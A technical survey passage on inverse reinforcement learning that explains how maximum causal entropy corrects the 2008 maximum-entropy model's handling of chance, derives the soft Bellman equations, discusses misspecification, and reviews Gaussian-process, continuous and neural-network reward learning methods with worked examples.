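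$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)\approx\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}\prod_t T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

### Choosing one's luck

Suppose an agent can choose a safe action with reward 0 or a gamble with reward +2 or −2, each equally likely. Both options have an expected reward of 0. The formula gives the safe path a weight of 1, the winning path ½$e^2$ = 3.69 and the losing path ½$e^{-2}$ = 0.07. The gamble's total weight is 3.76, so the modelled agent gambles with probability 3.76/4.76, or 79 per cent. It also wins 98 per cent of its gambles in the model, although the true chance of winning is 50 per cent.

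Averaging over draws would not have fixed this. The deterministic model gambles with probability 0.88 when the coin will land well and 0.12 when it will land badly. These average to one half only because this gamble is symmetric, and the agent still wins 88 per cent of the gambles it takes, as if it had seen the outcome beforehand.

| Model | Probability of gambling | Share of gambles won |
|---|---|---|
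| 2008, averaged over draws | 50% | 88% |
| 2008, tractable formula | 79% | 98% |
| Maximum causal entropy | 50% | 50% |

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) described this fault in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. The tractable formula lets an agent choose its next state in return for a penalty equal to the negative log of that state's probability. Here, guaranteeing a win incurs a penalty of ln 2, or 0.69, and earns a reward of 2.

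Under the original maximum-entropy model, the penalty for risk can be far too small. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) give an example in which a long path always leads to a goal worth 1, while a shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The shortcut is worth −49.5 on average. But the bad state adds only ½$e^{-100}$ to the shortcut's weight, so making that state worse changes almost nothing, and an agent that discounts delayed rewards heavily enough prefers the shortcut.

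These errors carry over into the inferred reward. Suppose the safe action now pays 1, and an expert whose true weight on money is 1 takes it 73 per cent of the time, earning 0.73 on average. At a weight of 1, the 2008 formula predicts average earnings of 1.54, because it treats the agent as able to make winning more likely. It matches 0.73 only at a weight of about 0.11, so an expert who was merely subject to chance appears to care little about money.

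The later justification by Snoswell and colleagues does not remove this problem, because it still lets the model change the coin's odds, though with a penalty, and no real policy can change them. But the assumption that chance matters little is reasonable when the stakes are small. If the gamble pays ±0.1, the formula gives the gamble a probability of 50.1 per cent.

### Randomness that the agent controls

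The remedy is to maximise only the randomness of the agent's own actions, each taken given what the agent has seen so far. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey built this on causally conditioned probability, a notion from the theory of communication channels with feedback:

$$P(A\,\|\,S)=\prod_t P(A_t\mid S_{1:t},A_{1:t-1}),\qquad H(A\,\|\,S)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(A\,\|\,S)\big].$$

$H(A\,\|\,S)$ is the causal entropy, in which the action at time $t$ depends on the states up to time $t$ and on nothing later. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), presents the principle as a general technique for settings where information arrives over time.

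The gamble shows why the two more familiar entropies are unsuitable. Ordinary conditional entropy measures how uncertain the actions are given all the states, including later ones. The final state (safe, won or lost) reveals the action, so this entropy is zero for every policy, and maximising it favours none of them. The entropy of the whole trajectory, as Gleave and Toyer show, equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the state transitions, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain results. An agent with no reward would gamble two thirds of the time, because gambling has two possible outcomes and the safe option has one. Causal entropy includes only the uncertainty in the agent's choice, so it is greatest when the agent gambles half the time.

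Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also proved that the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss among predictors that use only what has happened so far. The proof assumes that the dynamics and the expert's average feature counts are known, and the worst case is over all behaviour consistent with them. In the original gamble, the agent earns 0 on average however often it gambles, so the counts rule out no behaviour. Forecasting a 50 per cent chance that the agent gambles gives a log loss of 0.69 whatever it does. Forecasting 79 per cent gives 0.24 if the agent always gambles and 1.56 if it never does. The 2008 approach has no such guarantee when outcomes are random.

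### The soft Bellman equations

The problem is to maximise causal entropy over policies whose feature counts match the expert's, $\mu_E$. As in 2008, attach a vector of multipliers θ to the matching constraint and write $r(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$. With discounting, the Lagrangian is

$$\Lambda(\pi,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big]-\theta\cdot\mu_E.$$

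For fixed weights this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a bonus of −log π for each action, and the bonus is larger for less probable actions. One more multiplier per state and time step keeps the action probabilities summing to one. Set the derivative with respect to $\pi_t(a\mid s)$ to zero, divide by the discounted probability of reaching $s$ at time $t$, and collect everything that is the same for all actions into a term $V_t(s)$. The result is

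$$\log\pi_t(a\mid s)=Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s),$$

$$Q_t(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k>t}\gamma^{k-t}\big(r(s_k,a_k)-\log\pi_k(a_k\mid s_k)\big)\,\Big|\,s,a\Big].$$

The probabilities sum to one only if $V_t(s)$ is the log of the sum of $e^{Q_t(s,a)}$ over actions. The long expectation also collapses. At the next state $s'$, the average of $Q_{t+1}-\log\pi_{t+1}$ is exactly $V_{t+1}(s')$, which already includes everything that follows. This leaves the soft Bellman equations,

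$$Q_t(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s'),\qquad V_t(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)},$$

with the policy $\pi_t=\exp(Q_t-V_t)$. They are the usual equations for optimal values with a log-sum-exp in place of the maximum, and $V$ is the soft value function. In the original gamble both actions have $Q=0$, so each has probability one half. $V$ is ln 2, all of it entropy bonus.

The correction changes one term. Without discounting, the 2008 formula values an action at $r+\log\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')}$, which averages the exponentials of the next states' values and then takes the log. The causal version averages the values themselves, giving $r+\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$. The log of an average is never less than the average of the logs, so the 2008 formula overvalues every action whose outcomes vary in value. When that variation is small, the excess is about half the variance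 of $V(s')$.

To fit the weights, one computes $Q$ and $V$ backwards from the final step, then runs the policy forwards through the dynamics to get its feature counts. The gradient is again the expert's counts minus the policy's. The forward pass is exact this time because the model is a policy acting under the true dynamics.

### Likelihood, and the return of the old formula

These weights also maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. The dynamics contribute a factor that does not depend on θ, so the log-likelihood is, up to a constant, the expert's average of the discounted sum of $Q_t-V_t$. Substitute the soft Bellman equation for $Q_t$, and each $V_{t+1}$ cancels against the next step's $-V_{t+1}$, leaving

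$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[V_0(s_0)\big].$$

The gradient of $V_0$ is the policy's own feature counts, so climbing the likelihood and solving the constrained problem are the same procedure. (With γ below 1, $L$ is a likelihood only loosely, because it discounts the log probabilities of later actions.)

Gleave and Toyer point out that the cancellation assumes that outcomes in the data follow the dynamics, which may not hold in a small sample. Suppose an expert gambles three times and wins each time. Feature matching then requires average winnings of 2, which no policy can reach, so the weight on money grows without limit. Maximizing the likelihood of the expert's choices avoids this problem, because the model gives the gamble a probability of one half at every weight, and so the likelihood is the same at every weight. Maximum likelihood also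 allows a non-linear reward, such as a neural network. The maximum-entropy justification no longer applies in that case, though Gleave and Toyer say that the method still appears to work well in practice.

When each action has only one possible result, the expected $V_{t+1}$ in the soft Bellman equation is the value of the state that follows. The cancellation then holds along every path, not just on average. Without discounting, a path with total reward $R(\zeta)$ has probability $e^{R(\zeta)-V_0(s_0)}$, which is the 2008 distribution with $Z=e^{V_0(s_0)}$. The two models are therefore the same on a road map, so the taxi study needs no revision.

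### Three simulated tests

The 2010 paper's most direct test of the correction is a pursuit game. Three agents move on a four-by-four grid. Each agent's attempted moves succeed with a probability between 0.2 and 1, and each agent likes or dislikes sharing a square with each of the others. The experimenters generated 40-step sequences for six settings of the game, trained the models on five sequences per setting and predicted the actions in a sixth. The causal-entropy model predicted consistently better than a model that handles chance the way the 2008 formula does.

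The experimenters added noise to an optimal hovering controller for a simulated helicopter and recorded five 100-step trajectories. They compared controllers learned by maximum causal entropy and by maximum margin planning. The margin method did badly because no reward makes such imperfect flying optimal. The optimal controller for the causal-entropy reward did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true reward, and often better. This is good evidence that maximum causal entropy tolerates noisy experts, but the comparison did not include the 2008 model, so it provides little evidence about the correction for random outcomes.

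In the last test, a mechanic tests and replaces parts of a car that won't start, but can't directly see which part has failed. Causal entropy predicted the mechanic's next action better than a model based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the data. In all three tests, the experts were programs whose noise the experimenters had chosen.

### Tasks without a fixed end

With a fixed number of steps, the policy can depend on how much time is left, but many tasks have no natural last step. Bloem and Bambos (2014), in *Infinite time horizon maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, extended the method to these tasks by discounting both the feature counts and each step's contribution to the entropy. $V$ then no longer depends on the time step, so the same function appears on both sides of the soft Bellman equations. Their algorithms repeatedly solve for this function, evaluate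 the resulting policy and adjust the weights. They tested three versions on a small queueing network modelled on air traffic management. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) later adopted the discounted setting.

Discounting also keeps values finite despite the loops that made the 2008 partition function diverge, but the modelled driver can still circle too often. If the junction with two loops at −0.5 each also has an exit with zero reward, its value with γ = 0.9 is about 2.66, but the driver takes the exit only 7 per cent of the time. This is because choosing between the loops at random earns an entropy bonus of 0.69 a round, which outweighs the 0.5 penalty. The remedy is a larger penalty for circling.

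### The noisily rational expert

So far we have used entropy to choose among policies, but we can also read the resulting policy as a description of an expert who usually takes the better action and errs less when more is at stake. With two actions, the expert takes the better one 52 per cent of the time when the gap in $Q$ is 0.1, 73 per cent when it is 1, and 99.3 per cent when it is 5. Gleave and Toyer read the entropy bonus this way, as a means of treating poor actions as random mistakes. No demonstration then has zero probability, so one wrong turn no longer rules out the driver's true reward.

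The action-based model from the taxi study, usually called Boltzmann rationality, applies the same idea to the optimal $Q^*$. Its expert may choose a suboptimal action now, but it evaluates each action as though all its later choices will be optimal. The causal-entropy expert uses the soft $Q$, which accounts for randomness in its later choices and adds reward for it. Skalse and Abate think the causal-entropy objective may be a plausible model of bounded rationality.

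Economists interpret the randomness differently. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* explains that economists' methods attribute it to unobserved shocks to each action. For example, a driver who skips the faster road may have a reason that the observer cannot see. The interpretation affects how the reward should be used, because a machine that helps the driver should correct the choice if it was a mistake, but not if the driver had a reason for it.

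*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) objects that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational agent would have to know the value of every action exactly, which is an odd assumption about an agent that keeps making mistakes. The paper shows that if the observer assumes only that the agent is learning, so that its average regret vanishes, the observer can in general infer only the preferred action in each state. Under the Boltzmann assumption, by contrast, the paper bounds the error in the whole reward in terms of how often the agent visits each state. The observer then infers the strength of a preference from the pattern of mistakes, so a wrong model of the mistakes will distort the estimate.

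### When the mistakes are systematic

Real people make mistakes in consistent directions, and higher stakes do not always correct them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked how much such mistakes can distort the inferred reward. They measured the distance between two rewards after removing differences in shaping and scale, which do not affect how the rewards rank policies. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in reverse.

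They proved that no continuous model of behaviour, including maximum causal entropy, keeps this error below 1 for all rewards, however small the change in the observed policy. For example, if the safe action pays 1 and the gamble pays 0 on average, a nearly indifferent expert with a weight of 0.01 on money plays safe 50.25 per cent of the time, and one with a weight of −0.01 plays safe 49.75 per cent of the time. The two experts want opposite things, but a slight habit of pressing the left-hand button would hide the difference. Requiring larger rewards doesn't help, because shaping can make rewards arbitrarily large without changing behaviour.

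A slightly wrong discount factor can be as damaging. Suppose the expert uses γ = 0.98 and the learner assumes 0.99. Adding $1000\,(0.99\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s))$ to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state, is only shaping under the learner's discount factor, so the learner cannot detect the change. Under the expert's discount factor, an extra $10\,\Phi(s')$ remains, which can outweigh the rest of the reward. Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny error in the discount factor allows a distance of about 0.5 between the true and inferred rewards, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The same holds for any error in the dynamics. A wrong weight on the entropy term does no harm, since it only rescales the reward. The learner can therefore misjudge how noisy the expert is, as long as it assumes the right kind of noise.

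These worst-case results show that some pairs of rewards are easy to confuse, but not that a typical expert's reward belongs to such a pair, and the discount example needs a shaping term a thousand units high. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of these problems, provided that the true reward stays in the set. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), ranked the causal-entropy model between the Boltzmann model, which tolerates many kinds of error, and the assumption of perfect optimality, which tolerates none.

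The best recent reply, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), measures success differently, by how much an agent loses, under the expert's true reward and entropy bonus, if it follows the causal-entropy policy for the learned reward. When the expert departs from the model, the paper's guarantees hold with an extra error proportional to the expert's shortfall from the optimum. A habit that only slightly lowers the expert's performance therefore adds little error, though more demonstrations do not remove it.

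The two results are compatible. Mistaking a weight of 0.01 for −0.01 loses almost nothing if the learner then behaves as randomly as the expert did. But if a powerful planner maximises the learned reward without the entropy bonus, it takes the wrong action every time. Villin and colleagues also assume known features, bounded weights and exactly known dynamics, so their result does not cover the case where the dynamics are wrong. Their reply is fairly convincing for imitation, but the difficulty remains for finding out what people want, which is Skalse and Abate's main concern.

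Other work tries to improve the model of the expert. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own level of rationality, because a person showing a robot what to do may attend to some features and neglect others. The robot then asks for new demonstrations that focus on the neglected features, and the method fits these with separate rationality levels but the same reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a similar idea to people's comparisons of a language model's answers, giving less weight to comparisons that seem likely to be biased. Both approaches need a way to identify where the person is unreliable. Giving biased data less weight also helps only if there are better data to rely on. If every comparison is biased in the same direction, the learned reward will be too.

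## Gaussian-process inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum causal entropy corrected the treatment of chance, but its original form still defined the reward as a weighted sum of features. Suppose a driver likes speeding on an open road and dislikes it near a police car, and the features are "speeding" and "police nearby", each 0 or 1. In a weighted sum, speeding adds the same amount whether or not the police are there, so the reward must favour speeding in both situations or in neither. A designer can add a third feature for speeding near police, but has to think of it first, and a hundred features make 4,950 pairs to consider.

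In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) let the reward be a nonlinear function of the features. They kept the maximum-entropy model of a noisy expert and used a Gaussian process to decide which of the many possible reward functions to prefer.

### Gaussian processes and kernels

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, and a kernel gives the covariance between the values at any two inputs. Levine and colleagues used the kernel

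$$k(x,x')=\beta\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_j\lambda_j(x_j-x'_j)^2\Big),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the feature values of two states, β is the overall variance and $\lambda_j$ is the weight on feature $j$. States with similar features get similar rewards. The weights determine which features count towards similarity: if $\lambda_j$ is large, a small change in feature $j$ can change the reward a lot, and if $\lambda_j$ is zero, feature $j$ has no effect. These weights differ from the reward weights of the linear methods, because they measure how much a feature matters and not whether the expert likes it.

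Suppose the rewards at a few points are given. Collect them in a vector $u$, write $K$ for the matrix of covariances between the points, and $k_x$ for the covariances between these points and a new input $x$. The reward at $x$ then has a Gaussian distribution with

$$\text{mean}=k_x^\top K^{-1}u,\qquad \text{variance}=k(x,x)-k_x^\top K^{-1}k_x.$$

For example, suppose there is one feature, β and λ are both 1, and two points at 0 and 2 have rewards of 1 and −1. The covariance between the points is $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, and $K^{-1}u$ is (1.157, −1.157). An input of 0.5 has covariances of 0.882 and 0.325 with the two points, so its mean reward is 1.157 × (0.882 − 0.325), or about 0.645.

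| Feature value | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.645 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 5 | −0.01 | 1.00 |

The mean is close to 0 at 1 because the two known rewards cancel. It is also close to 0 at 5, where the known rewards have almost no influence and the estimate returns to the prior, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

### Fitting rewards that nobody has observed

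Ordinary regression uses measured outputs. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), a review, describes reward estimation this way, with noisy observations of the reward. But IRL has only the expert's actions, so Levine and colleagues treated the rewards $u$ at chosen locations, called inducing points, as unknowns and fitted them together with the kernel parameters θ.

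For this they needed the probability of the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ given $u$ and θ, which is an average over all the reward functions that pass through the inducing points:

$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid u,\theta)=\int P(\mathcal{D}\mid r)\,P(r\mid u,\theta)\,dr.$$

This integral has no closed form, because finding $P(\mathcal{D}\mid r)$ means solving the soft Bellman equations for each reward $r$. Levine and colleagues assumed that the Gaussian process has no variance once $u$ is fixed, so that the reward everywhere equals the mean. The integral disappears, and the objective has two terms:

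$$\underbrace{\log P\big(\mathcal{D}\mid r=K_{ru}K^{-1}u\big)}_{\text{fit to the demonstrations}}+\underbrace{\log P(u,\theta)}_{\text{prior}},$$

where $K_{ru}$ holds the covariances between all the states and the inducing points. The first term is the sum of $Q-V$ over the recorded actions, with $V$ the soft value function. Levine and colleagues call this the maximum entropy model, but it is the causal version. The second term, up to a constant, is

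$$\log P(u,\theta)=-\tfrac12u^\top K^{-1}u-\tfrac12\log|K|+\log P(\theta).$$

The quadratic part penalises rewards that differ between similar states. In the example above, the penalty is 1.16 for rewards of 1 and −1, and 0.88 for rewards of 1 and 1. If the points are half a unit apart, the penalties are 8.5 and 0.5. The demonstrations then have to be about $e^8$, or 3,000, times as probable under the contrasting rewards to offset the larger penalty. The log-determinant favours simpler kernels, under which the rewards at different points vary together.

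Fixing the reward at its mean discards the variance, which is the last column of the table. Levine and colleagues defend this by arguing that the mean is the most likely reward in a new environment, where they would use it. But the variance already understates the uncertainty, because it treats $u$, the rewards at the inducing points, as exact, even though a handful of demonstrations leaves them uncertain.

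### When a feature's weight falls to zero

As the weight λ in the example shrinks toward 0, the covariance between the two points, $e^{-2\lambda}$, approaches 1, so the kernel treats them as the same state. If their rewards stay at 1 and −1, the quadratic penalty rises from 1.16 at λ = 1 to about 50 at λ = 0.01. The rewards therefore have to become equal, and one of the points is redundant.

This is the right behaviour for an irrelevant feature, but it also allows a degenerate solution. If both rewards are zero, the quadratic penalty vanishes. The log-determinant part then contributes 0.01 at λ = 1, 1.62 at λ = 0.01 and 6.21 at λ = 0.000001, and it grows without limit as λ falls towards zero. The fit to the demonstrations stays finite, because an expert with no reward chooses at random and every action has some probability. The optimiser can therefore keep improving the objective indefinitely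 by moving towards the all-zero reward that troubled Ng and Russell. Ordinary regression avoids this problem because measured outputs cannot shrink to zero, as Levine and colleagues explain on their conference poster.

They closed the loophole in two steps. They assumed a little noise in the positions of the inducing points, which multiplies the covariance between any two distinct points by $\exp(-\sigma^2\sum_j\lambda_j)$. With their setting of σ² = 0.005, two points that coincide on a single feature of weight 1 have a correlation of 0.995, not 1. This keeps $K$ invertible when some features become irrelevant, but fails if all the weights go to zero together, or if β does. They therefore added a prior on the kernel parameters,

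$$\log P(\theta)=-\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(K^{-2})-\sum_j\log(\lambda_j+1).$$

The trace becomes very large when the reward at one inducing point almost determines the reward at another. In the two-point example, its penalty is about 1 at λ = 1 and nearly 1,300 at λ = 0.01, far more than the possible gain of 1.62. The sum over features has the opposite effect, pushing weights towards zero unless the demonstrations support them.

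### Inducing points, warping and local optima

The simplest choice is to make every state an inducing point. But each step of the optimisation inverts $K$, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inducing points. On a grid of 1,024 cells, the inversion takes roughly 500 times as long with every cell as an inducing point as it does with 128 points. The time for the rest of the Gaussian-process computation grows only in proportion to the number of states. Levine and colleagues used the states that the expert visited plus some random ones. In principle, the number of points needed depends on how complicated the reward is. Two well-placed points can represent a reward with two constant regions, though nobody knows in advance where to put them.

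The basic kernel is equally smooth everywhere, which suits some rewards badly. A driver may care a great deal whether a police car is one or three car lengths away and not at all whether it is ten or twenty. The warped kernel first passes each feature through a sigmoid,

$$w(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-m)/\ell}},$$

where the centre $m$ and scale $\ell$ are further parameters to learn. With $m=2$ and $\ell=0.5$, distances of 1 and 3 become 0.12 and 0.88, while 10 and 20 both become almost exactly 1. The reward can then change quickly around two car lengths and stay flat beyond.

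Learning the kernel makes the objective non-convex, so the optimiser can stop at a poor local optimum. Warping makes this worse. As $\ell$ becomes small, the sigmoid turns into a step and the gradient with respect to its centre vanishes, so the optimiser can't move a misplaced step. Levine and colleagues reduced the problem by restarting the optimiser from several random settings, and warned that more complex kernels might need better optimisers.

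### Objectworld and the police car

The main test, objectworld, is a 32 by 32 grid of randomly placed objects, each with an inner and an outer colour. The agent moves in one of four directions or stays put, and 30 per cent of actions send it in a random direction. The reward is positive in cells that are both within three cells of outer colour 1 and within two cells of outer colour 2, negative in cells within three cells of colour 1 only, and zero elsewhere. Being near colour 1 is therefore good or bad depending on whether colour 2 is also near. The inner colours and any further outer colours are distractors. With two colours, the learner receives either four distances or 128 yes-or-no features indicating whether those distances are below various thresholds.

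Levine and colleagues sampled eight-step demonstrations from a noisy expert of the kind the maximum-entropy model assumes. They computed the optimal policy for each learned reward and measured how much value it lost under the true reward, both on the training map and on four new maps with the objects in different places. They repeated each test eight times. From 16 demonstrations upwards, the Gaussian-process rewards performed as well as the true reward, which is impressive because 16 demonstrations contain only 128 steps and the grid has 1,024 cells. With 32 demonstrations, performance held up as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12.

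Of the two strongest competing methods, maximum entropy with a linear reward could not represent the interaction between the colours, even with a penalty that favours few features. The other, an earlier method by the same researchers, builds logical combinations of features and assumes that the expert acts optimally. It found an overly complicated reward under which the expert's random mistakes were optimal. The demonstrations came from the maximum entropy model, which gave the entropy-based methods an advantage over this earlier method but not over each other.

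The highway task used both human and synthetic demonstrations. A car can switch between three lanes and drive at up to four times the traffic's speed. The intended rule was to drive as fast as possible, but at no more than double the traffic's speed within two car lengths of a police vehicle. With synthetic demonstrations and discrete features, the Gaussian process was only modestly better than the other methods on the training highways, but far better on new ones. The other methods had learned rewards that worked on one stretch of road but relied on the wrong features.

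The Gaussian process also came closest to the intended behaviour when the demonstrations came from human drivers. It performed similarly with human and synthetic demonstrations, which Levine and colleagues take as a sign that the model of noisy behaviour reflects human error reasonably well. This is weak evidence, because the drivers were following the experimenters' rule in a simple simulator.

Levine and colleagues also warn that they chose tasks on which linear methods would struggle. They expect linear maximum entropy to do about as well as their method when good features are available and the true reward is a weighted sum of them. The results show that the method can find interactions between features, but not how often real tasks contain interactions that a designer would miss.

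### Preference graphs

Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, developed a separate method that shares the abbreviation GPIRL. They gave each action its own Gaussian process over states and turned the demonstrations into preferences. At each observed state, a graph has the expert's actions in the top layer and all other actions in the bottom layer, with an arrow from each top action to each bottom one. An arrow from $a$ to $b$ means that the expert prefers $a$, and its probability is

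$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ the noise level. With σ = 1 and a gap of 1 in $Q$, the probability is 76 per cent, close to the 73 per cent of the entropy model. If the expert took several different actions in the same state, a further term favours rewards that make their values equal.

In Qiao and Beling's method, finding the rewards is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also global. They assume that the expert continues with the observed actions, which makes $Q$ linear in the rewards. By contrast, Levine and colleagues solve for a new policy every time the reward changes, and their soft values are not linear in the reward. Qiao and Beling's problem is convex only for fixed kernel parameters, however, which they choose in a separate step.

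They tested the method on small problems. On a grid where moves went in the intended direction 65 per cent of the time, they learned rewards from incomplete observations and used them to solve 1,000 new problems. The method reached the expert's goal more often than Ng and Russell's linear method, especially with few observations. In another test, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to escape a valley. They showed the learner only half of the states, and the inferred reward led to policies about as fast as those from the true reward. They compared the method only with Ng and Russell's, so these results don't show whether preference graphs are better than the entropy likelihood.

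### Demonstrations that are only locally optimal

All these methods need dynamics that allow planning over a manageable set of states. A robot arm with four joints has eight state dimensions, and dividing each into ten values gives a grid of 100 million states. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) avoided the grid by approximating the partition function near each demonstration.

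They expanded the total reward of a trajectory to second order around the demonstrated actions. With $g$ for the gradient of the total reward with respect to the actions, $H$ for its matrix of second derivatives and $d$ for the number of action values, the log-likelihood becomes

$$\tfrac12g^\top H^{-1}g+\tfrac12\log|-H|-\tfrac d2\log2\pi.$$

A reward scores well if the demonstration lies near a steep peak. Suppose the only action is a steering angle $a$ and the reward is $-\tfrac w2(a-c)^2$. The formula gives the log density of a Gaussian with mean $c$ and variance $1/w$. Fitting it to demonstrations of 0.9 and 1.1 gives $c=1$ and $w=100$. A smaller spread would give a larger $w$, meaning the driver seems to prefer angles near $c$ more strongly.

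This approximation ignores distant alternatives. That is a disadvantage when the expert has chosen the best route overall, but it helps when the expert's route is only the best among similar ones. In a simulated navigation task, the method recovered the right behaviour from demonstrations that were only locally optimal, whereas ordinary maximum entropy did not, however many demonstrations it was given.

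Levine and Koltun tried both a linear reward and the Gaussian-process reward, with the same priors as in 2011. On a two-joint robot arm, both versions succeeded when the features were 25 bumps spaced evenly over the workspace, which formed a good linear basis for the reward. Only the Gaussian process succeeded when the features gave just the position of the arm's tip. The linear version needed fewer demonstrations when the features suited a linear reward, as in the navigation task, which supports the caveat from 2011.

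They also learned three driving styles from sixteen 13-second human demonstrations in a simulator with continuous steering, throttle and brakes. They compared the learned behaviour with human driving not used for training, measuring average speed and the time spent within two car lengths behind or in front of other cars.

| Style | Driver | Average speed | Close behind | Close in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
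| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 km/h | 3.5 s | 12.5 s |
| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 km/h | 3.5 s | 16.7 s |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 km/h | 7.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 km/h | 4.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Tailgating | Learned | 97.5 km/h | 111.0 s | 0.0 s |
| Tailgating | Human | 115.3 km/h | 99.5 s | 7.0 s |

The three driving styles are easy to tell apart, though the learned tailgater is slower than the human one, and the learned evasive driver follows other cars more closely than the human one does. The method requires smooth features and a fixed time horizon. It also assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes, whereas maximum causal entropy had recently extended the approach to random ones.

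### The neural-network rival

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network. Training needs only one change to the entropy gradient. For each state, subtract the model's expected number of visits from the expert's, and use the result as the error signal for the network's output:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\sum_s\big(\mu_E(s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big)\frac{\partial r_\theta(s)}{\partial\theta},$$

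where $\mu_E$ and $\mu_\theta$ are the visit counts and θ now stands for the network's weights. If the network is a single linear layer, the last factor is the feature vector, and the formula reduces to the feature-matching gradient of 2008. A penalty on large network weights takes the place of the Gaussian-process prior.

Wulfmeier and colleagues objected that the Gaussian process needs more computation as the number of inducing points grows, and so as the reward becomes more complex. A neural network takes the same time to evaluate however many demonstrations it was trained on. On objectworld, the network needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian process to reach the same performance, and was slightly more prone to overfitting when the researchers added distractors.

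They also designed a test of the kernel's weakness. In binaryworld, every cell is red or blue, and the nine features are the colours in the surrounding three-by-three block. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Changing one cell from red to blue can therefore reverse the reward. With unit weights, the kernel gives such a pair of blocks a covariance of 0.61. But two blocks with four blue cells each, none in the same place, have a covariance of only 0.02, although their rewards are equal. The Gaussian process produced rewards that were too smooth and needed examples of many of the 512 possible blocks, while the network learned to count the blue cells. So when there is little data, the prior helps only if similar features mean similar rewards.

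Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, stacked a second Gaussian process on top of the first. The lower process maps the features to a hidden representation, and the upper one maps that representation to rewards. Blocks that are far apart in the original features can then be close together in the hidden representation. After training on binaryworld, blocks with equal rewards formed clusters there.

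The exact likelihood of this model is intractable, so Jin and colleagues maximised a lower bound on it. Their method outperformed the single-layer Gaussian process on objectworld, binaryworld and the highway task, and on binaryworld the gain was largest on new maps. They ran the other methods on objectworld with code released by Levine and colleagues. They did not compare their method with Wulfmeier and colleagues' network, so it is unclear whether the deep Gaussian process needs fewer demonstrations than a network on the same task.

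### Uncertainty about the reward

The neural-network methods that followed kept the nonlinear reward and some form of regulariser, which *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* later reinterpreted as a choice of distance between behaviours. They dropped the distribution over rewards, but this changed little in practice because Levine and colleagues had used only its mean in 2011. Jin and colleagues kept uncertainty in the hidden layer during training, but they also used point estimates for new maps because the full calculation required too much computation.

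Levine and colleagues suggested that a cautious policy could use the variance to avoid states where the reward is uncertain, and that an interactive system could use it to request expert demonstrations in those states. In the example with two inducing points, a planner that uses only the mean ranks feature values of 1 and 5 equally, whereas a cautious one ranks 1 higher.

The estimated reward is most uncertain in states that experts rarely visit, including the bad states they avoid. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, by Lee, Choi and Oh, adds demonstrations of what not to do. It gives each demonstrator a proficiency $l$ between −1 and 1, and multiplies the kernel between two demonstrators' rewards by $\cos(\tfrac\pi2|l-l'|)$. This factor is −1 between an expert at 1 and an anti-expert at −1, so a state that attracts the anti-expert gets a low reward. A demonstrator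 at 0 provides no information about the expert's reward. On objectworld, a mixture of good and bad demonstrations gave more accurate rewards than the same number of good ones. However, the bad demonstrations came from a program that maximised the reversed reward, and few people could demonstrate bad behaviour, such as bad driving, as consistently.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the IRL methods which have reached real-world scale generally still learn a single reward. Their own method puts a Gaussian process on the optimal action values $Q^*$. Finding $Q^*$ from a reward requires planning, but the reverse takes one step:

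$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

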